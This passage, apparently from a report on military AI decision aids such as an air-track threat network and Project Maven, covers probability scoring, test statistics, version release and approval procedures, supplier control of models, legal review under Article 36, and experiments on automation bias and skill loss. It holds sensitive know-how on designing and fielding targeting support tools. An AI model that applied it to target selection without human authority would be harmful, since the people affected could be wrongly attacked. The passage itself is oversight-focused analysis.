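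The panel should also look for arrows and hypotheses missing from the model, because comparing numbers will not reveal them. If the panel's members all learned a figure on the same course, their agreement is weak evidence that it is correct.

Testing the whole system requires realistic scenarios, with late reports, duplicate reports, a faulty sensor and some aircraft that fit none of the model's hypotheses. The developer shouldn't write all of them, because a developer who never thought of friendly drones won't include any. Exercises also tend to contain far more attacks than real life does. If half of the test tracks are hostile, more than 99% of the silent tracks outside the lane will be hostile, compared with 76% in the sector where 2% of tracks are hostile. Testers therefore have to reweight the results to match the expected mix of traffic before reporting how reliable an alarm is.

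One run per scenario is too few when a language model does part of the work, because the same model can give different answers in different runs, as Jensen and colleagues found. The version under test includes the prompt, the document store and the tools as well as the model, because changing any of these can change the answer.

### Scoring the probabilities

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a model states 0.8 in 100 assessments and 60 of them prove true. Each of the 60 contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the other 40 contributes 0.8² = 0.64:

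(60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.28

Stating a probability of 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24, and stating 0.5 every time, which gives the commander no information, would have scored 0.25. The model did worse than a constant 0.5, even though its estimates were on the correct side of 0.5 more than half the time.

The gap between 0.28 and 0.24 is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, the penalty for poor calibration. A developer can remove it by converting the model's 0.8 into 0.6. The other 0.24 remains because the model gave all 100 cases the same number, which did not separate the 60 from the 40. Reducing that part requires better evidence or a better model.

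Ten assessments would have been too few to show any of this, because a perfectly calibrated model that assigns each one a probability of 0.8 will be right on six or fewer about 12% of the time.

Brier scores also depend on how common the event is. In the sector where 2% of tracks are hostile, a model that ignores every report and always gives a 2% probability that a track is hostile scores 0.0196, which looks very good. The air-track network scores 0.0082 if all its figures are right. That is 58% lower, and this comparison is more useful than either score alone.

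Human judgement is the other obvious comparison, but few scores for it have been published. A well-known exception is *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, in which Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at separating what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was that they expressed more doubt than their record justified.

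Those were strategic forecasts by specialists, so they don't show how well a watch officer judges an aircraft in two minutes. But they are a reason to doubt that every reasonable model will beat the staff it is meant to help. In the Bloomberg figures, soldiers also recognised tanks more often than Maven did. A fair comparison would score officers and the model on the same recorded reports, up to the same cut-off time.

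### How an average can hide harm

A revision can raise the overall score and still make the model more dangerous. Suppose a test set contains 950 civil tracks and 50 hostile ones.

| Result | Old version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Civil tracks labelled civil | 860 | 890 |
| Civil tracks labelled hostile | 90 | 60 |
| Hostile tracks detected | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| Hostile tracks missed | 10 | 20 |
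| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92% |

Overall accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but the number of missed attackers has doubled. Civil tracks dominate the average because there are 19 times as many of them as attackers. A program that labelled every track civil would be 95% accurate, making it more accurate than either version.

Whether the revision is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. It avoids 30 false alarms but misses 10 more attackers, so it is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. The commander should probably reject it if a false alarm only leads to a phone call to air traffic control, but might accept it if a false alarm could lead to a missile being fired at an airliner. A developer who picks the version with the best average makes this choice without the authority to do so, and may not notice.

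The commander should set a minimum detection rate for hostile tracks and a maximum false-alarm rate for civil ones before seeing the test results. Separate limits for jamming, bad weather and each theatre are also useful, although small samples give imprecise results. For example, if the model detects 30 of 50 hostile tracks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

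Testing both versions on the same tracks gives more information from a small group. For example, the revised version might miss ten hostile tracks that the old one caught, and catch none that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, all ten differences would favor the same version in about one in 500 tests.

### Error-free trials

A test without errors supports only an upper limit on a model's error rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without an error, so 300 error-free trials support the claim that the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* error-free trials support an error rate below 3/*n*, so a claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000. If one error occurs, the 1% claim needs about 470 trials instead of 300.

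Each trial has to be one in which the error in question could occur. To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of hostile aircraft, testers need 300 hostile tracks, which means about 15,000 tracks in a sector where 2% are hostile. A test set with 50 hostile tracks, all detected, supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred radar sweeps of the same ten aircraft are closer to ten independent trials than to 300.

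Strictly speaking, the trial count restarts at zero after a revision, because the 300 earlier trials were run on a different model. Some of the results can still apply if the change is small and easy to trace. If a developer edits a single rate in a small network, testers can calculate the effect on every combination of reports. Retraining an image classifier changes all its parameters together, so testers can't calculate the effect this way and have to run the test cases again.

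Rerunning the same 300 cases is quick, but they become less useful as a test each time. Suppose a team tries 20 candidate versions that each have a true error rate of 1% and make errors independently of one another. Each candidate has a 4.9% chance of passing without an error, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team will release that version and believe its error rate is below 1%.

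The remedies are to hide part of the test set from the developers, record how many candidates they tried, and keep adding cases. Adding enough cases is difficult at the pace of Project Maven's work in Africa Command, where staff retrained an algorithm six times in five days. Supporting a claim of a 1% error rate for each version with new cases would have taken 1,800 trials with confirmed answers in those five days.

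### Releasing a changed version

Suppose jamming has started, and the developer wants to raise the civil non-reply rate in the air-track network from 0.05 to 0.30. The developer first runs both versions on a frozen test set, which contains recorded tracks with confirmed identities and stays the same between versions. If the set changed each time, a higher score might come from an easier test rather than a better model. The staff can add a new set when conditions change, as long as they keep the old one for comparison.

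Here the frozen set would reveal a problem with the new version, even though its probabilities are more accurate. Suppose the operators' display raises an alarm at 50%. With the old version, the alarm goes off for aircraft that are silent and outside their lane, which catches 76% of hostile aircraft. The new version gives those aircraft a probability of 34%, and no other combination of the two signs scores higher, so the display would never raise an alarm again.

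The alarm fails once the civil non-reply rate passes about 0.155. To let software update that rate automatically up to 0.40, testers would also have to lower the alarm threshold. Otherwise, they would have to cap the updates at 0.15. The thresholds and display settings are part of the version, so they belong in the test.

After testing on the frozen set, the new version runs in parallel with the old one for several days. Both receive the live reports, but operators still see only the old version's output. An analyst looks at every track on which the two versions differ by more than, say, 20 percentage points. Parallel running can expose a broken data feed or a slow calculation that a test on recorded data would not. It can't always show which version is right, because confirming an aircraft's identity may take weeks.

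Not every change needs all of this, so the staff should decide in advance which changes need which tests. One workable division is:

| Change | Tests before use | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, within limits already tested | Daily replay of a few recorded tracks | Given in advance |
| One rate outside those limits, or a new alarm threshold | Frozen test set and a short parallel run | Named approver |
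| A new hypothesis, variable or link | The same, plus panel review and new scenarios | Named approver, after consulting the commander |
| A retrained classifier or a replacement language model | Full testing, as for a new system | Named approver and commander |

The approver should be an identifiable person other than the developer. An approval is most useful if it specifies the version, its settings, the place and purpose it covers, and the date it expires. Otherwise people can easily treat an approval given for one border sector in March as covering the whole theatre in November.

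Users then need to know what has changed in terms they can apply. For example, they should be told that radio and transponder silence now counts for much less because of jamming and that the alarm threshold is lower, not just that the model has been updated to version 4.2. Otherwise, operators who have learned when to distrust the old version may distrust the new one in the wrong situations.

Finally, the staff needs to be able to return to the old version, which means keeping it installed and practising the switch. Restoring the old software doesn't recall estimates that other headquarters have already received, so someone has to find everything the faulty version produced and recalculate it. Sometimes the old version is no longer fit for use either, for example because jamming has made its non-reply rate wrong. The staff may then switch off the probability and show operators only the reports.

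All this takes time, and delay can do harm. Sadeghian and colleagues mostly got better results without a trial stage. A staff under attack may reasonably accept a version after an hour of testing. It should then show operators a range instead of a single probability, and limit the approval to a day or two so that the emergency version doesn't become permanent by default.

### When the supplier controls the version

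No release procedure works if the model can change without the staff knowing. When a language model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it, edit its hidden instructions or tighten a filter without changing the name on the screen. A customer that holds the model's weights (its learned parameters) on its own computers is better protected, because the supplier can change the model only by delivering a new file. But whoever runs the platform can still install that file, change the prompt or connect the model to other data. Palantir runs the platform for Maven, while the language model came from Anthropic.

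A supplier's ability to alter its model became a legal issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the public dispute to a clash over contract terms in February. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

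That argument seems to apply to any supplier that can change a model already in service, but the same access also lets the supplier repair a dangerous fault quickly. Changing suppliers doesn't remove the problem, and it discards the old model's test record. A more practical protection is a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of any change, and keeps the old version available until the customer has finished testing its replacement.

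Customers can also check for changes themselves. Suppose a language model extracts values from the same 200 recorded messages each morning and normally makes about 4 errors. If it makes 12 one morning, somebody has probably changed something, because ordinary variation would produce a result that bad less than once in 1,000 days. The staff can stop using the model until they find out what changed.

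### When a change calls for a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Britain and Denmark are parties to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy.

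It remains unclear whether decision-support systems need such a review, according to Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*. They set out four criteria proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

- whether the system could make it harder for a state to comply with the law of armed conflict
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it provides intelligence that a commander can act on, as opposed to merely presenting information
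- whether its developers intend it to contribute to harm or damage on the battlefield, directly or indirectly, and it is capable of doing so

A screen that plots radar tracks would probably fall outside these criteria. A program that ranks the same tracks by threat and sends the list to a missile crew would meet all four, even though a person still gives the order to fire. Klonowska argues that such programs should be reviewed because recommendations can pass through a chain of machines and people and end in an attack, even if none of the software is inside a weapon.

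There are reasonable objections to requiring legal review of planning tools. A commander must obey the law in each attack whatever the software recommends, and reviewing every tool would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. A broad enough reading of "means or method of warfare" could also include word processors. Klonowska's third and fourth criteria help narrow the scope by excluding software that only stores or displays information.

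Revisions make the question harder because Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, as well as weapons modified after passing a review. Taken literally, the second category would cover every parameter update to a decision aid that had once been reviewed, so six retrainings in five days would require six legal reviews.

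A more workable approach is to ask whether the change affects something the lawyers relied on. Suppose they accepted the air-track aid on the understanding that it only informs the watch officer, covers one sector, and wrongly labels no more than 1 civil aircraft in 100 as hostile. Changing the non-reply rate within tested limits affects none of these conditions. Sending the output straight to missile crews would justify a new review, and so would a revision that wrongly labels 5 civil aircraft in 100. Moving the aid to a sector with far more airliners would also justify one, even if the code stayed the same.

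This approach depends on lawyers writing down the facts behind their approval, so that the person approving a release can check each change against them. It can also fail if several small revisions, each too minor for a review, together turn an aid that displays aircraft into one that selects them. Comparing each release with both the previous release and the version the lawyers last examined would expose this.

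Trabucco and Larsen also see procurement as a way to get assurance about these systems. They recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about an aid's training, testing and risks to meet the standard of a reasonable commander. This information would be useful however the Article 36 question is settled, because a commander who knows only that an aid "passed its tests" can't tell whether a later version still has the properties that mattered.

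### The rules in the United States

The US Defense Department has had a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, Manual 5000.101, since December 2024. Its Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that under the directive, senior officials normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters use, unless the department grants a waiver for urgent military need. A decision aid that recommends targets to a person can influence an attack without counting as a weapon under the directive.

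Congress took a broader approach in section 1533 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section orders the Pentagon to set up a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, documentation, test procedures and the time periods for validating a model. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

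The deadline for establishing the team was 1 June 2026. The department has until 1 January 2027 to choose the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI, until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. The team is due to close at the end of 2030, and the department must name its successor six months earlier.

So by law the assessments could finish more than two years after the act passed, and a supplier may release several generations of a model in that time. Basumallik and colleagues warned about this mismatch. They also noted that Congress set no performance thresholds, which they found understandable because numbers written into law go out of date. But without thresholds, section 1533 will be only as strict as the framework the team writes. The section also lets the team decide how soon a revised model needs another assessment.

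AGORA's copy of the section limits major systems to those with at least 500 users a year in the department, among other conditions. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, passes that threshold, but a model like Raven Sentry, built for a small intelligence staff, might not. As Basumallik and colleagues pointed out, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and the section does not make clear how the department should assess them.

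Other parts of the same act also relate to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a required security policy for the department's AI, which must address data poisoning, and testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies. Another provision creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out models without affecting live operations. Basumallik and colleagues noted that this provision contains little about how a model should move from a sandbox into real use, which is where a release procedure would begin.

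The office in charge of much of this work has been understaffed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the programme's division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, other priorities came first, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the department address its staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

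These figures measure staffing and paperwork, so they don't show whether any particular model was badly tested, and other offices also test military software. But the division belongs to the office whose head must lead the section 1533 team, and having seven out of ten posts empty is a poor start for an organisation that has to assess every major AI system by January 2028.

In November, after the office had become the Super Intelligence Office, Vincent reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven programme, and that an anonymous source said several other senior posts were unfilled. Outsiders and some Maven users may not know who is responsible for approving a new version, though the Pentagon may well know.

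Meanwhile, the department's leaders have pushed for speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote "speed wins" from a January 2026 strategy memo by Defense Secretary Hegseth. They also describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having more suppliers would make the military less dependent on any one of them, but every switch to a different model would also produce another untested combination of model, prompt and data.

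In the subcommittee text of May 2026, Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a framework for rapidly deploying AI on platforms shared across the department, with the aim of making new systems available within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include security tests and a registry of each system's version history and performance, and it would have to comply with existing test requirements.

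Thirty days is enough time to run a model on a large frozen test set many times, but probably not enough to collect ground truth from a parallel run. The more serious risk is that people confuse security approval with approval of the model's performance. A model could pass its security checks and appear on a shared platform before anyone had measured how well it reads radar logs, and an officer might assume from its presence there that this had been measured.

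Section 1513 of the same text is closer to what a staff needs. It would require the department to update its policies on weapons and on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The new policies would have to include procedures for rapidly fielding a system after material changes to its software, model, data or operational context, and a schedule for re-examining approved systems. Including data and context is sensible because a model's performance can drift as they change. But the text doesn't define a "material" change. If that is left to the developer, the revision that missed 20 attackers could pass as a routine improvement.

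Neither proposal had become law by mid-September 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Democrats opposed it mainly because of the war in Iran. A vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed 50 to 46. By 18 September the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Negotiators could still change or drop either section.

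### The rules in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It tells defence teams how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI, covers risk management, the assurance of complex AI applications and relations with industry. The report describes this work as groundwork for organisational change, so it is better evidence of how the ministry is organising oversight than of how well any fielded model performs.

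## Showing the assessment to operators and measuring their reliance on it

An accurate model helps only if operators read its output correctly and can tell when to doubt it. Both depend partly on the display. In the example of the silent aircraft, after the staff added the hypothesis of a friendly drone, the model gave 44% to a friendly drone, 41% to a civil flight and 15% to an attacker. A developer could show these probabilities in several ways.

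| Display | What the operator sees | What the operator can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer alone | "Friendly drone" | That this answer is more likely wrong than right |
| Probabilities for several answers | Friendly drone 44%, civil flight 41%, attacker 15% | That the figures depend on one unanswered radio call |
| Interactive view of the evidence | The same figures, with the reports and assumptions behind them, which the operator can change | Which reports or hypotheses the model lacks |

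Showing only the most likely answer makes the assessment quickest to read and does little harm when that answer's probability is 99%, but at 44% it is a poor summary. An operator who sees only "friendly drone" has no reason to check whether the aircraft is an airliner, which is almost as likely, or to warn anyone about a possible attack.

The list of probabilities solves that problem, but it doesn't show where the figures came from. With the interactive view, the operator can remove the unanswered call and see the probability of an attacker fall back to 5% and that of a civil flight rise to 85%. The operator can also test what happens if jamming silences 30% of civil pilots instead of 10%. The civil flight then becomes the most likely answer, at 68%, and the attacker drops to 8%. So the most useful next step is probably to find out whether civil radios are working.

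Interacting with the assessment takes time, and an operator who already suspects an attack can keep changing the inputs until the result matches that suspicion. The software should therefore record these trial calculations and keep them separate from the official estimate.

### What a threshold hides

Many displays turn probabilities into bands. Bladon and colleagues (2006) described a decision aid from the British defence company BAE Systems for naval operators. Its threat bands change at 50% and 75%. Bands like these make a crowded screen easier to scan, but they exaggerate small differences between values on either side of a threshold and hide differences within a band.

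On a display with the same bands, the air track that was silent and outside its lane would just reach the top band, at 75.6%. If the developer raised the civil non-reply rate from 5% to 5.2%, the probability would fall to 74.9% and the track would drop a band. A rise from 51% to 74% would nearly triple the odds of an attack without changing the band. Tracks at 76% and 99% would also look alike, even though about one in four tracks at 76% is harmless, compared with one in a hundred at 99%.

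Bands also hide uncertainty about the model's numbers. Varying the experts' figures for civil aircraft within reasonable limits moved the air track's probability between 44% and 94%, a range that covers all three bands.

The right threshold also depends on what the operator might do. Suppose a missed attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call to air traffic control. The call is then worth making whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A track at 24% is well above that threshold but would be in the lowest band. Firing a missile would need a far higher probability, so one pair of thresholds can't suit both actions. It would help to show the probability next to the band, and whether it has recently risen or fallen. The software could also wait for a change of a few percentage points before moving a track to another band, so that a track near 75% doesn't keep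 switching between two.

### The BAE Systems experiment

After BAE Systems had validated the aid's Bayesian network part by part, Bladon and colleagues tested whether the aid helped operators. The 14 experienced operators in the test each worked both with the aid and without it.

With the aid, the average time to respond to threats fell 14%, from 13 minutes 14 seconds to 11 minutes 24 seconds. The average number of platforms (ships, aircraft and so on) that operators classified correctly rose 17%, from 26.86 to 31.43. The paper reports this gain as 14.5% because it divides by the aided figure instead of the unaided one. Correct judgements of hostility took slightly longer with the aid, perhaps because operators spent time reading its output. Eleven of the 14 operators preferred to have the aid.

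These results are encouraging, and they come from real operators, which is rare in this field. But the operators also improved substantially through practice at the exercise itself. Having half of them start with the aid and half without it can balance this learning effect on average, but not reliably in a group of 14. If one operator classified 14 more platforms through practice alone, the group's average would rise by one platform, and the entire gain was only 4.57.

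The workload was also low, so operators had time to do much of the job by hand. The aid might save more time on a busy watch, but busy operators might also check its output less. The averages don't show how often operators accepted a wrong answer. If operators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. People can also prefer an aid that makes them less accurate.

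### Measuring reliance

Operators can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough independent checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it despite good evidence that it is reliable. The rate at which operators agree with the aid can't distinguish either tendency from good judgement, because a careful operator with an accurate aid will agree with it most of the time.

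A better method is to record the operator's judgement before and after the aid's output appears, and compare both judgements with ground truth. Suppose an operator judges 200 tracks as hostile or civil and initially disagrees with the aid on 40. The aid is right on 25 of these and the operator on 15. An operator who always adopts the aid's answer corrects 25 errors and makes 15 new ones. Overall accuracy improves by 10 tracks, which may satisfy the commander even though the operator has contributed nothing. An operator who adopts the aid's answer on 20 of the 25 tracks where it is right, and on only 5 of the 15 where it is wrong, improves by 15 tracks.

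This method catches errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone overlooks an attacker because the aid raised no alarm. To find those, a staff has to include recordings of attackers that the aid missed and see whether operators notice them.

### Experiments on following advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on whether people defer to a robot when identifying targets. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile. The instructions reminded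 them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in a university laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, since they were right more often than chance and it was not. Random agreement was also somewhat harmful, because it raised people's confidence in their first answer by about 16 percentage points.

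These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stressed that the task did not resemble real target identification. Participants also had almost no way to check the robot's advice, because the symbol had vanished and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident than those who changed it (about 66% against 49% in the laboratory).

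*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant spent ten rounds deciding whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

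Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. These figures also count changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence rather than error.

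*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

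The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages are low partly because the total includes rounds with right advice. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age and a few other differences, and got 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. On both measures, the cadets made this mistake about half as often as the civilians.

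Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concluded that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice, because anyone who received it and kept their answer seems to count as rejecting it, even if their answer was already correct. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which gives roughly 520 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have excluded many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

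The experiment can't establish that military training explains why the cadets did better than the civilians. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers from a class in which fewer than half responded, and they scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment covers the practice scores but not every other difference between the groups. The cadets also weren't experienced watch officers, and they weren't under fire during the experiment.

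The rates for cadets and for Holbrook's participants also contradict each other less than they seem to. Holbrook's 58% and 67% include only cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas the cadets' 8.3% includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. This suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they can see the evidence, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied only whether they could see it.

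*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study of moral choices. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises with either a robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human one (21). They then used a five-point scale to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

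No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may come from being asked again. Still, the similar results for robots and people suggest that replacing the software with a human analyst would not by itself protect a commander from undue influence. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, too, respondents changed their answers most often when the adviser was a human analyst described as well trained.

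### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Both aircraft experiments described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Among the 9,000 adults, describing an AI adviser as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who had done badly in practice changed their answers about equally often under either description. Those with perfect practice scores changed theirs about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still being tested.

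The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues interpreted this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the label contained no information about accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, and a misleading label would have influenced them just as much. A staff that puts "tested" on a screen should therefore be sure that the tests covered the system's current version and the current theatre.

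A general warning seems to achieve little. Holbrook's robot told participants it was fallible, and they still followed it in most disagreements. High reliability does not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because an operator who has seen an aid be right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next answer.

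None of these labels included a figure. "Extensively tested" is much vaguer than "in jamming, 28 of every 100 tracks with these signs proved hostile", from which an operator could judge how far to trust an alarm and in what conditions. A specific record would probably help more than a vague label, but these experiments can't show how much more.

### Expecting the old version's mistakes

Once operators have learned where an aid fails, an update that changes where it fails can make their decisions worse, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with online workers who judged whether objects in a game were defective. The workers could accept an AI's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward and no risk.

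The AI started out 80% accurate. Accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, because for every 100 objects, 80 gains of 4 cents offset 20 losses of 16 cents. But the errors followed a pattern. The AI might, for example, fail on all blue squares. A worker who learned the pattern could accept everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through 150 objects, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, the AI made errors on objects it had previously got right, and they did worse than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%. A worker who still accepts everything except blue squares will accept all the new errors if they fall outside the blue squares. Of 100 recommendations, the worker then accepts 80, of which 65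 are right and 15 wrong, and the average reward drops from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for model updates, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They compared classifiers trained on 200 examples with ones trained on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The larger training sets improved every classifier, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76, so in the worst case the new classifier got 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong.

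Like any average, the score can hide a large decline in a small class. The revision tested earlier improved overall accuracy but detected 30 hostile tracks instead of 40. If it kept all 860 correct civil labels, its compatibility score would be 890/900, or 0.99, but the figure operators need to know, the score for hostile tracks alone, would be 30/40, or 0.75.

Developers can also train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty for each error on a case that the old version got right. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy. Adding the penalty makes sense when conditions have stayed the same. If the enemy has started jamming, however, the old version's answers are no longer reliable, and operators have to change their expectations anyway.

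The game gave workers feedback after every object, so they could relearn the error pattern quickly. In a headquarters, confirmation may take weeks, so an operator could rely on outdated expectations for much longer. But experienced officers know their subject, while the researchers designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at it. The size of the effect in a real operations room is therefore unknown.

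Operators can't be expected to notice model updates without being told. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 online participants search for matches to old portraits, mostly of American Civil War soldiers. For each search, the software used either a facial-recognition model from 2017 or one from 2021. The newer model returned 20 candidates on average and the older one 378. Yet participants judged correctly whether the model had changed since the last search only 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing. They noticed 57% of real changes and recognised only 38% of the cases where the model had stayed the same. The portrait usually changed between searches, which made the comparison harder, but the tracks on a radar screen also change.

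Operators' trust can also lag behind changes in a system's reliability. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI was right, and they bet less after researchers inserted between one and nine confident but wrong answers. After about 25 further examples, they were again getting better at judging when the AI was right, but they still bet too little and so earned less. An operator who has seen a faulty version may likewise underuse the repaired one, even after being told that the fault is gone.

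### Loss of skill

Operators need their own skills to catch the aid's errors and to keep working when jamming or a failed update disables it. The loss of these skills may not show up in ordinary performance figures. Suppose an operator classifies 90 of 100 tracks correctly without the aid and 95 with it. A year later, the aided score is still 95, but the unaided score has dropped to 80. Staff can detect this drop only by testing the operator without the aid.

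Direct evidence from military staffs is scarce. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a related effect in a classification task. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors did not decline over the following trials. The errors also spread to ambiguous cases. The participants seem to have learned the AI's faulty rule rather than forgotten how to do the task. If the same happens in headquarters, staff who return to manual work after discovering that a version of the AI is faulty would still make some of its errors.

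The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, would require the Defense Secretary to assess how AI affects the effectiveness, skills and readiness of service members. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 4 June. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *WARP Act of 2026*, the assessment would identify the jobs in which losing skills matters most, measure how long people retain skills and how quickly they recover them, and compare performance with and without AI. It would have to begin by 1 August 2027.

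Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026) reported in June that key provisions, including the assessment of essential skills, were in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Even if they survive negotiations, the assessment would come late, because the best comparison would be with people's skills before they began using AI, and Maven is already in wide use. The Pentagon could still test new arrivals' skills before they receive an account. Any headquarters could also start sooner by having operators work through a few recorded watches without the aid every few months.

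### Training and display choices

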